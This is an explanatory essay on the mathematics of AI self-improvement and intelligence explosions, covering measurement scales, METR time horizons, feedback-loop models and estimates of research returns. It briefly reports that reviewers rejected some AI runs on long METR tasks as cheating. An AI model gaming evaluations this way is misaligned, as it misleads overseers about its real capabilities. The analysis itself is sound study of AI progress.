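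The chess result is based on plenty of data, but Elo is a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds of winning by about four, so playing strength grows roughly as computing power to the power of 0.6. Thompson and colleagues estimated an exponent of only 0.05 because they used the logarithm of the Elo rating, which is the logarithm of a logarithm. The twelvefold difference between the exponents comes entirely from the choice of scale.

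It matters for the next step in Thorstad's argument, which is that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires faster-than-exponential growth in computing power. This is true if intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, but not for sublinear growth in general. If intelligence grew with the square root of computing power, for example, quadrupling computing power every year would double intelligence every year, and both would grow exponentially.

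The same applies to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its size, training data and computing power increase. Thorstad says in a footnote that these are power laws and that the leading versions fall short even of the proportionality Chalmers needs. But a power law turns exponential growth in the input into exponential change in the output, at a lower rate. And scaling laws relate error to computing power, whereas Chalmers's thesis relates a designer's intelligence to the intelligence of what it designs.

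### The 33-million-fold increase

Thorstad has a second argument for sublinear growth. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he expects many readers to find implausible.

It does sound implausible, which is a good reason not to measure intelligence by transistor counts. But that doesn't show what the right measure is, or that intelligence grew more slowly than exponentially on that measure. Chess programs became hundreds of thousands of times stronger in the Bradley-Terry sense. That may sound strange too, but it is a statement about odds that anyone can check.

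Thorstad's follow-up is harder to answer. He says that anyone who claims an increase of this size must explain which notion of intelligence makes the claim true, and why growth in that kind of intelligence should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design AI, or extraordinary powers over the world. A proponent can always make growth exponential by choosing a suitable scale, but then has to show that a thousandfold gain on that scale matters, since the rise in chess strength, for example, changed very little outside chess.

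Part of Thorstad's point about computing power also holds on any scale, because changing the scale does not reduce the computing power needed to get from one program to a better one. On the trend that Thompson and colleagues found, a program that beats the current best at odds of 10 to 1 needs about 45 times as much computing power, and a program that beats that one at the same odds needs 45 times as much again. Whether capability per unit of computing power falls as programs improve does depend on the scale. It falls on both of the usual chess scales, where ten times the computing power only multiplies the odds by four or adds 242 points. It can rise on an unusual scale, such as the odds of winning a match in which two players keep playing until one leads by two wins. Those odds are the square of the odds of winning a game, so ten times the computing power would multiply them by about 16.

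Thompson and colleagues worry that such increases will become unaffordable because the price of computing power is now falling more slowly. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each better AI system contributes enough to research to produce the next improvement, by finding more computing power or needing less of it. Evidence from chess can't settle this, because getting better at chess doesn't make a program better at designing chess programs.

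### METR's time horizon

Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and said nobody had yet offered a plausible one. In March 2025, the year after his paper appeared, the research organisation METR published a candidate called the time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI system six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which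 this curve crosses 50 per cent. GPT-5 has a 50 per cent time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50 per cent horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a range of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has not fitted an S-curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, and until it does, tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

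The most recent part of the trend is the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking that number literally because the test has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for them are guesses. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and had no estimate for several of the leading models of spring 2026. Cheating is another problem. Metavert reports that in one METR evaluation, reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the runs initially counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

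### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more kinds of ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* explains that the index combines at least four scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability). Individual benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, but combining them allows comparisons between models released years apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

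The highest score has risen in a straight line. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that it had risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The trend for earlier kinds of model was 6 points a year. The top score in the data was about 162, for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Extending the line gives almost 169 for early December.

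The time horizon has grown exponentially and the ECI linearly, over much the same period and for many of the same models. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose about fivefold, from 2 hours 17 minutes to 12 hours, while the ECI rose 3 per cent, from 150 to 155. Like Stockfish's 23 per cent, the 3 per cent means little because the scale has no natural zero.

The difference comes from the units. A time horizon is a number of hours, and the tasks range from seconds to many hours. An ability score usually works more like an Elo rating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index scaled to match the ECI:

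log(odds of a correct answer) = a × (ability − difficulty)

Here *a* is a constant for each question. Every extra point of ability multiplies the odds of answering that question correctly by the same factor, so the odds grow exponentially when ability rises at a steady rate. If the ECI's points behave the same way, its straight line and METR's exponential can both describe the same progress.

In that report, Epoch AI compared the logarithm of METR's time horizon with the ECI. Both followed roughly straight lines that became steeper when reasoning models arrived. The mathematics index did too, and progress on the three measures became about two to three times as fast. The time horizon itself therefore grew exponentially both before and after the change, but at a faster rate afterward.

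This is evidence that progress sped up, but not that it keeps speeding up. Two straight lines predicted later results best overall, but several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not determine the shape. A fourth measure, based on programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, which makes models easier to train.

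### When a measure goes to infinity

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale, but whether it is singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, depends on the scale much less. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. As *A* grows hyperbolically from a thousand to a million to a billion, its base-10 logarithm rises only from 3 to 6 to 9, but the logarithm has no upper limit, so both reach infinity on the same date. Switching between similar measures can therefore turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't make singular growth finite.

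This favours the definition of an intelligence explosion used by Cunningham and colleagues, on which capability goes to infinity in finite time, over definitions that require exponential growth. But their definition is much harder to test. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out such growth unless researchers already know the form of the curve, because later growth can always make up for what happened earlier. Researchers can observe whether a trend is exponential on a given scale, but they can't observe whether it will go to infinity, even though that mostly doesn't depend on the scale.

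If two measures of capability are not similar, one can become infinite while the other stays finite. Suppose an AI system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task, and this chance falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Chance of failure per hour | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8.3 hours |
| 1 | 6% | 11 hours |
| 2 | 4% | 17 hours |
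| 3 | 2% | 34 hours |
| 4 | 0% | infinite |

The horizon grows by 35, 52 and 102 per cent in successive years and becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100 per cent, even though reliability improves by the same amount every year. Ord compares this to the infinity at the edge of a black hole in Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates and not from the black hole itself.

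METR's horizon could show the same effect, so a sudden upward turn in it would not be enough to show that an intelligence explosion had begun. Ord notes that a system with an infinite horizon would perfectly complete tasks of any length of the kinds in METR's test, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Other systems could still be far better at harder problems, or need much less computing power. Measures of computing efficiency call for the same caution, since even unlimited computing power might not help much in fields where nobody can reliably score the answers. The horizon also does not measure how quickly a system works, and Ord's condition for singular growth is that each round of improvement takes less time than the last.

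## How strong must the feedback be for progress to accelerate?

Economists who model recursive self-improvement mostly measure how efficiently AI software uses computing power, rather than how intelligent it is. If a new method lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, efficiency has doubled, and nobody has to decide whether the new software is twice as intelligent. Economists can use this measure to calculate how much AI must contribute to AI research for progress to keep speeding up.

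### From human researchers to AI researchers

Several of these models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant representing their productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, doubling their number doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the percentage growth rate that a team of constant size can achieve falls by 29 per cent every time *A* doubles. With any β above 0, such a team can't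 sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to exponential growth in the population.

AI changes this because better technology then brings more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, as well as humans would. The number of AI researchers is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

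dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the equation dA/dt = kA^p again, with k = δC^λ and

p = 1 + λ − β

The growth exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas. Equivalently, the returns to research effort, *r* = λ/β, must be greater than 1.

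This derivation does not assume exponential growth. The shape of growth follows from λ and β, and it is exponential only if the two are equal. The model does assume that AI has taken over all the research, that λ and β stay constant as efficiency rises, and that a fixed stock of chips doesn't hold the research back in some other way.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, rather than in intelligence. He sees the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if its assumptions hold. If AI can't do all the research, the feedback is weaker than the model assumes.

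### A toy model of the threshold

The research organisation Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how many papers the next doubling takes.

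| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | Returns to research effort (r) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 ... | 2, 3, 4.5 ... | about 0.6 | about 19 years |
| 2, 4, 8 ... | 2, 2, 2 ... | 1 | 20 months |
| 2, 3, 4.5 ... | 2, 1.5, 1.1 ... | about 1.7 | about 7.5 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the one where progress accelerates. The number of researchers doubles with each doubling of efficiency, so diminishing returns stop the acceleration only if each doubling needs at least twice as many papers as the one before. In the bottom row, the doubling times add up to eight months, when efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

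### Two quantities called r

Papers on this subject use *r* for two different quantities. Forethought uses it for λ/β, as here, while Ord uses it for the growth exponent, which is *p* here. Both quantities pass 1 at the same point, so confusing them doesn't change the answer to whether progress accelerates, but it does change the answer to how fast. If the growth exponent is 2, efficiency reaches infinity at time 1/*k*. If returns to research effort (λ/β) are 2, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, the exponent is only 1.3 and efficiency reaches infinity later, at 3.3/*k*.

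Nor does *r* determine *p*. If *r* is 1.2, the exponent is 1.17 when λ is 1 and 1.1 when λ is 0.6.

*r* is useful because researchers can estimate it before AI takes over the research. In Jones's equation, if the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at *r* times that rate. So if the research workforce has long grown by 10 per cent a year and efficiency by 12 per cent, *r* is about 1.2. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects such estimates for software, which fall on both sides of 1. Applying such a figure to AI researchers assumes that they will face the same returns as the humans did.

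### Close to the threshold

Suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, then *r* is 1.2 and *p* is 1.1, so progress accelerates and each doubling of efficiency takes 7 per cent less time than the last. If β is 0.8, then *r* is 0.75 and *p* is 0.8, so progress slows and each doubling takes 15 per cent more time than the last. The table compares the two cases with exponential growth, all starting at the same speed.

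| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2, p = 1.1 | Exponential (p = 1) | r = 0.75, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.1/k | 2.3/k | 2.9/k |
| Hundredfold | 3.7/k | 4.6/k | 7.6/k |
| Thousandfold | 5.0/k | 6.9/k | 14.9/k |
| Millionfold | 7.5/k | 13.8/k | 74/k |
| Infinite | 10/k | never | never |

People in this debate would call the left-hand column an explosion and the right-hand column a fizzle, but the fizzle takes only about 40 per cent longer to reach a tenfold gain and three times as long to reach a thousandfold gain. A change in *k* could easily outweigh this difference. If the fizzle began four times as fast as the explosion, it would reach a thousandfold gain sooner. The two cases differ enormously only over very large gains, or when *r* is far from 1, as in the top and bottom rows of the toy model.

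Forethought makes a similar point with an example in which software takes a month to double for the first time after full automation. If *r* is 0.7, later doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year and then slows further. Forethought very roughly compares this gain to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, including the gains from more and better chips, but this gain would start from AI that could already do all AI research. If *r* is 3, later doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series of doublings would take about 81 days in total.

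Sustained exponential growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Forethought suggests this could happen if governments and companies put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow, much as countries imposed and lifted COVID restrictions. They might even aim for a constant growth rate. Without such steering, growth in these models would probably be faster or slower than exponential. The two sides therefore disagree about how λ compares with β, rather than about whether an explosion "assumes exponential growth".

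### Adding up the feedback loops

Jones's equation has only two exponents and treats both as constants. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Their basic model has two loops that lead from efficiency back to the speed at which efficiency improves:

- Existing methods make it easier or harder to find new ones.
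- More efficient software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster.

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.3 per cent, the loop has a strength of 0.6. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1.

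In the model with AI researchers, the loop through existing methods has a strength of 1 − β and the loop through AI research has a strength of λ. Their sum, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent. The general condition therefore gives the same threshold, but it also allows the elasticities to change as AI improves and covers partial automation. Suppose *r* is 1.2 but humans still do so much of the work that a 1 per cent rise in software efficiency adds only 0.5 per cent to total research effort. The feedback is then 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, well short of the 1 that acceleration requires.

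Because elasticities can change, acceleration can start and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they expect AI progress to come in spurts because AI will help more with some parts of model training than with others. Their example is kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double their speed.

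Other loops run through hardware and money. AI can design better chips, and revenue from AI pays for more of them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add the values of *r* for the separate loops together. Suppose that a doubling of research effort eventually brings 0.6 doublings of software efficiency and 0.7 doublings of chip performance. Neither alone is enough for progress to accelerate. But the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.3 times, which is enough. The wider loops take longer, since a new generation of chips takes much longer to arrive than new software.

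Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to the whole economy. They find that growth becomes explosive if the technological loops, combined with an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

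Feedback loops can also connect competing companies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the threshold as a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, each improvement in AI leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original one. In the model with AI researchers, the reproduction number equals *r*. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold even if every company is below it. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and improvements spread between them with a strength of 0.4. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

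### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In all the models so far, progress that accelerates for good also reaches infinity at a finite date. This follows from the use of powers of *A*, and it stops being true in more general equations. Suppose that the speed of improvement is any positive function of the current level, *f*(*A*). Climbing a small distance d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of all these small times:

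t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

Growth is singular if this integral is finite. For *f*(*A*) = kA^p with *p* above 1 and a starting level of 1, the integral equals 1/(k(p − 1)). Setting *p* = 1.1 gives the 10/*k* in the table.

This is useful even if the exponent varies. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if the speed of improvement always stays at or above a curve of this kind with an exponent greater than 1. Capability can't reach infinity in finite time if the speed always stays at or below a curve with an exponent of 1 or less. Neither condition covers functions that grow slightly faster than *A* but more slowly than any higher power of *A*.

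The simplest example is dA/dt = A log A. If *B* is the logarithm of *A*, the equation becomes dB/dt = B, so *B* grows exponentially and *A* grows as an exponential of an exponential. If *A* starts at 10, it reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and more than 10^20 after three. *A* is still finite on every date because its logarithm is.

Ord suggests that AI research could follow this equation if AI researchers learn from one another. Each one's contribution might then rise with the logarithm of their total number, making total progress proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by its logarithm. Kurzweil proposed the same form in a 2003 exchange with the writer Vernor Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Although he popularized the term "singularity", he thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely because he found it hard to see how a finite world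 could produce infinite knowledge.

If AI improved continuously, growth of this kind would be unusual, because a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would end it. Ord argues that such growth is the normal kind of super-exponential growth when a model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

### Improvement in rounds

The equations above assume that every gain in efficiency immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to the howl from a microphone placed too close to its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. People barely notice such short steps, but a round of AI improvement can take months or years.

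If improvement is continuous and follows the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², with *A* starting at 1 and time in years, *A* reaches infinity after exactly one year. If improvement instead comes in year-long rounds, each adding A² at the end, *A* is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but *A* can't reach infinity in finite time, because any finite period contains a finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. *A* stays finite however large the gain per round, as long as the generation time (the length of a round) doesn't shrink towards zero.

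Ord turns this into a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive rounds take, and let G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on be the gains they bring, none of them negative. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... add up to a finite total, and
- the gains G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + ... add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds have ended by any given date, so capability has risen by only a finite amount. If the gains have a finite total, capability can never exceed the starting level plus that total. Together, the conditions are also sufficient. Because the gains add up to infinity, capability passes any given level after finitely many rounds, and because the times have a finite total, those rounds all end before that total has elapsed. Capability therefore passes every finite level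 by a fixed date.

Neither condition can make up for the failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the versions here, capability starts at 1 and the first round lasts a year.

| Length of the nth round | Effect of each round | Level after four rounds (about two years) | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n years | multiplies A by 2^A | a number with 620 digits | never |
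| 1/n^1.01 years | adds 1/n to A | about 3.1 | after about 101 years |

The rounds in the top row shrink too slowly for their total length to be finite, while those in the bottom row shrink just fast enough. Only the bottom row is singular, yet it is not the more alarming of the two. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens in the limit, which can be a very poor guide to the next few years.

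The theorem also shows why a falling doubling time is not evidence of a singularity. In the example where each yearly round adds A², *A* doubles once in the first year and almost 11 times in the fifth. Each year's average doubling time falls, from 12 months to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1, and keeps falling towards zero. But each round still takes a year, so *A* stays finite at every date.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

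Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions. Its rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, which adds up to four years, while the gains in speed keep growing. The tenth doubling would come about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and infinitely many more would follow in the time left.

Moravec later found that computers don't need to double in speed each time. Suppose that every generation takes the same amount of work and that the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first. Speeds then go 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and the percentage gains fall from 300 to 125, 78 and 56. These diminishing returns would violate Chalmers's proportionality thesis at every level. But the time each generation takes also falls, as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and the total approaches about 1.64 times the length of the first. If the first generation took two years, speed would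 reach infinity in a little over three years. If the *n*th generation were only *n* times as fast, the times would fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, their total would have no limit, and there would be no singularity.

Both models leave out a great deal. Ord notes that making faster chips has taken ever more researchers and money, that physics limits chip speed, and that factories need time to produce each new generation. Forethought considers a software version in which AI systems find ways to train their successors faster, so generation times fall without new chips. Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum in this case too.

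### From human speed to machine speed

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity but may change little else. Suppose that rounds in Solomonoff's model can't be shorter than a month. They last 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. The tenth doubling, which brings the total gain to a thousandfold, comes after 51.5 months instead of just under 48. The twentieth, which brings it to a millionfold, comes ten months later.

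On Ord's path from exponential growth at human speed to exponential growth at machine speed, the growth rate likewise rises while AI shortens the rounds of improvement, then levels off once they can't get any shorter. Later, capability nears a ceiling and growth slows to a stop. This path assumes that each round raises capability by a constant percentage, which Ord finds plausible. If each round added a constant amount instead, growth at machine speed would be linear.

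How long the growth rate keeps rising depends on which rounds of improvement AI can shorten. In Ord's examples, a round takes decades for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, months for better ways to train a model, and seconds for changes to the surrounding software that lets a model use tools. The shortest rounds probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. For example, an AI that keeps redesigning its surrounding software but not the underlying model might get somewhat better, but is unlikely to keep improving forever.

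Progress might stop before it reaches the limit of what any intelligence could achieve, either because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or because of a flaw in the AI system that started the process. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

Burtsev's model includes a delay and a ceiling. If an improvement takes half a year to feed back into research and the reproduction number is 1.2, an extra 1 per cent of efficiency leads to at most an extra 1.2 per cent half a year later. More chips or researchers can bring the process closer to that limit, but only a shorter delay or stronger feedback can take it past the limit. As AI nears the ceiling, the reproduction number drops below 1 and the amplification ends, unless a new approach to AI raises the ceiling.

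He ran the model with different feedback strengths and two arbitrary thresholds, one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, and one for superintelligence. The figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Always below the threshold for acceleration | 21 | 53 |
| Slightly above it for a while, well before AGI | 13 | 12 |
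| Far above it | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback too weak to sustain itself still brings superintelligence 22 years earlier. In the third row, the self-amplifying period ends well before AGI arrives, but it shortens the wait for superintelligence by decades. In the model, the speedup depends on how far the feedback rises and for how long, and passing the threshold causes no sudden change.

### What measurements can establish

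Because the change is gradual, it would also be hard to see. Burtsev points out that AI could progress quickly with feedback below the threshold because companies were adding chips and researchers. It could also have crossed the threshold unnoticed, because amplification is slow at first. The steepness of a benchmark curve is therefore not evidence of whether AI progress has become self-amplifying.

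Measuring the feedback directly would help, but Ord's warning about measurements over a limited range applies here too. If researchers found a growth exponent of 0.8 throughout a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency, they might conclude that progress is fizzling out. But if the exponent then rose to 1.1 and stayed there, efficiency would still reach infinity, after a total time of about 55/*k*. If they instead measured 1.1 over the same range and the exponent then dropped to 0.8 and stayed there, efficiency would never reach infinity. The same problem arises when improvement comes in rounds, because the first few terms of an infinite series don't determine whether its total is finite.

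Measurement error makes this worse near the threshold. If λ is 0.6 and the best estimate of β is also 0.6, an error of 0.1 in β could put the exponent anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. With an exponent of 0.9, efficiency never reaches infinity, while with 1.1 it does so at time 10/*k*. The time to a thousandfold gain varies much less, from about 10/*k* with an exponent of 0.9 to about 5/*k* with 1.1. Data too poor to show whether growth is singular may therefore still allow a rough estimate of how much AI will improve over the next few years.

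Ord still counts an exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against. He would combine this evidence with evidence about whether the exponent is rising or falling, and how fast and how far generation times can shrink. Generation times are easier to observe than returns to research, because a company knows how long it takes to train a model. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

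## Do diminishing returns stop self-improvement?

Returns to research are harder to observe than generation times. Critics of an intelligence explosion expect these returns to shrink, and hardly anyone disagrees, but shrinking returns can lead to very different outcomes. In every row of the table, an AI system becomes 10 per cent better in its first round of improvement.

| Gain in successive rounds | Total gain after 10 rounds | Total gain after 1,000 rounds | Rounds to become 100 times better |
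|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 21% | 21% | never |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... | 33% | 110% | about 6 × 10^19 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% ... | 159% | about 10^41-fold | 49 |

The top row is Chalmers's example of gains whose sum has a limit. In the middle row, the gain is 10 per cent divided by the number of the round. The sum of these gains has no limit, but even at a billion rounds a second the system would take about 1,900 years to become a hundred times better. Shrinking gains can also barely slow improvement, as in the earlier example, where each gain was 1 per cent smaller than the one before and the system became a hundred times better in 65 rounds. Returns diminish in all these cases except the bottom row.

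The top and middle rows start with the same two gains, so nobody could tell them apart after two rounds. The table also leaves out how much research goes into each round. If every AI system does more research than its predecessor, the gains can hold steady or grow even though each unit of research achieves less.

### Fishing for ideas

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The first catches are easy, because those fish live in shallow water and are quick to bite. The remaining fish are shrewder and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. He reports that many social scientists think nearly all research eventually gets harder in this way.

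Two of his examples come from medicine and farming. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought about half as much growth as before.

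Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Charles Jones, found that the research effort needed for each doubling had risen eighteenfold. Thorstad, who also used this finding against Bostrom, calls the rise unsustainable and says that most forecasters think Moore's law has already ended or will end this decade.

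The chip figures show that ideas got harder to find, but only slowly. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which puts the returns to research effort, *r*, at roughly 5. Each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. In the models of self-improvement, progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much research as the last. Forethought gives similar figures for the cost of computing: an *r* of about 7 over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though it suspects that both are somewhat too high. These figures also overstate what researchers alone contribute, because they measure the returns to all research spending, including equipment. As Chan and colleagues point out, extra researchers without extra equipment would achieve less.

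The result is the opposite for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and his co-authors' estimates imply an *r* of about 0.32 for productivity, so each doubling would take almost nine times as much research as the last. If AI research were like that, self-improvement would quickly fizzle out. The fishing argument applies to both chips and the wider economy, so it cannot settle whether the feedback in AI is strong enough.

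Replying to a critic online, Thorstad wrote that diminishing returns are obviously not a decisive obstacle, since a proponent can offset them by assuming stronger growth elsewhere. He counts them among five grounds for doubt that proponents need a strong argument to overcome. His answer is fair, but it also means that sceptics must do more than point to diminishing returns. The economic models already include them, in the exponent β, and the argument is now about whether *r* is above 1.

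### What extra intelligence is worth

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a different argument from diminishing returns in his 2018 post on the Princeton CITP blog. Felten was concerned with how much better a more intelligent machine would be at designing machines. The Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while both computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, he reasoned, then a machine's skill as a designer rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence:

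dI/dt = k log I

With this equation, a rise in intelligence from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the speed of improvement. Over a long time *T*, intelligence grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Felten wrote that he had studied computational complexity, the theory of how much more one can achieve with more computing power, more deeply than most people. He found such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design.

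The logarithm comes from the Elo scale. Measured by the odds of winning, playing strength rises roughly as computation to the power of 0.6. If design skill depended on intelligence in that way, the growth exponent would be 0.6, and a hundredfold gain would take about 13/*k*, compared with 99/*k* for linear growth and 4.6/*k* for exponential growth. The chess comparison suggests slower than exponential growth on both scales, but growth looks nearly linear only on the Elo scale.

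Felten's equation also describes a single designer. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many designers, the amount of design work can double even if none becomes smarter. Estimates of *r* are meant to cover this case.

### How researchers estimate r

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an *r* of 0.27. This method works only if both have been growing exponentially for long enough to settle into a steady relationship.

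In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) compared this simple ratio with more careful statistical estimates for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They had 255 measurements of its progress over about a decade, which they converted from Elo ratings into savings in computing power. They measured research effort by the number of test games its developers ran each day.

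| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and error. Logic solvers look for ways to make a complicated logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources. The chess range is a rough conversion from the standard error of 0.15.

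Four of the five ranges include 1. The field with the best data has a central estimate below 1, while the two fields closest to modern AI have central estimates above 1. The simple ratio can be badly wrong. In chess, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the testing effort by 23 per cent, which gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. Part of the efficiency gain came in one jump in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

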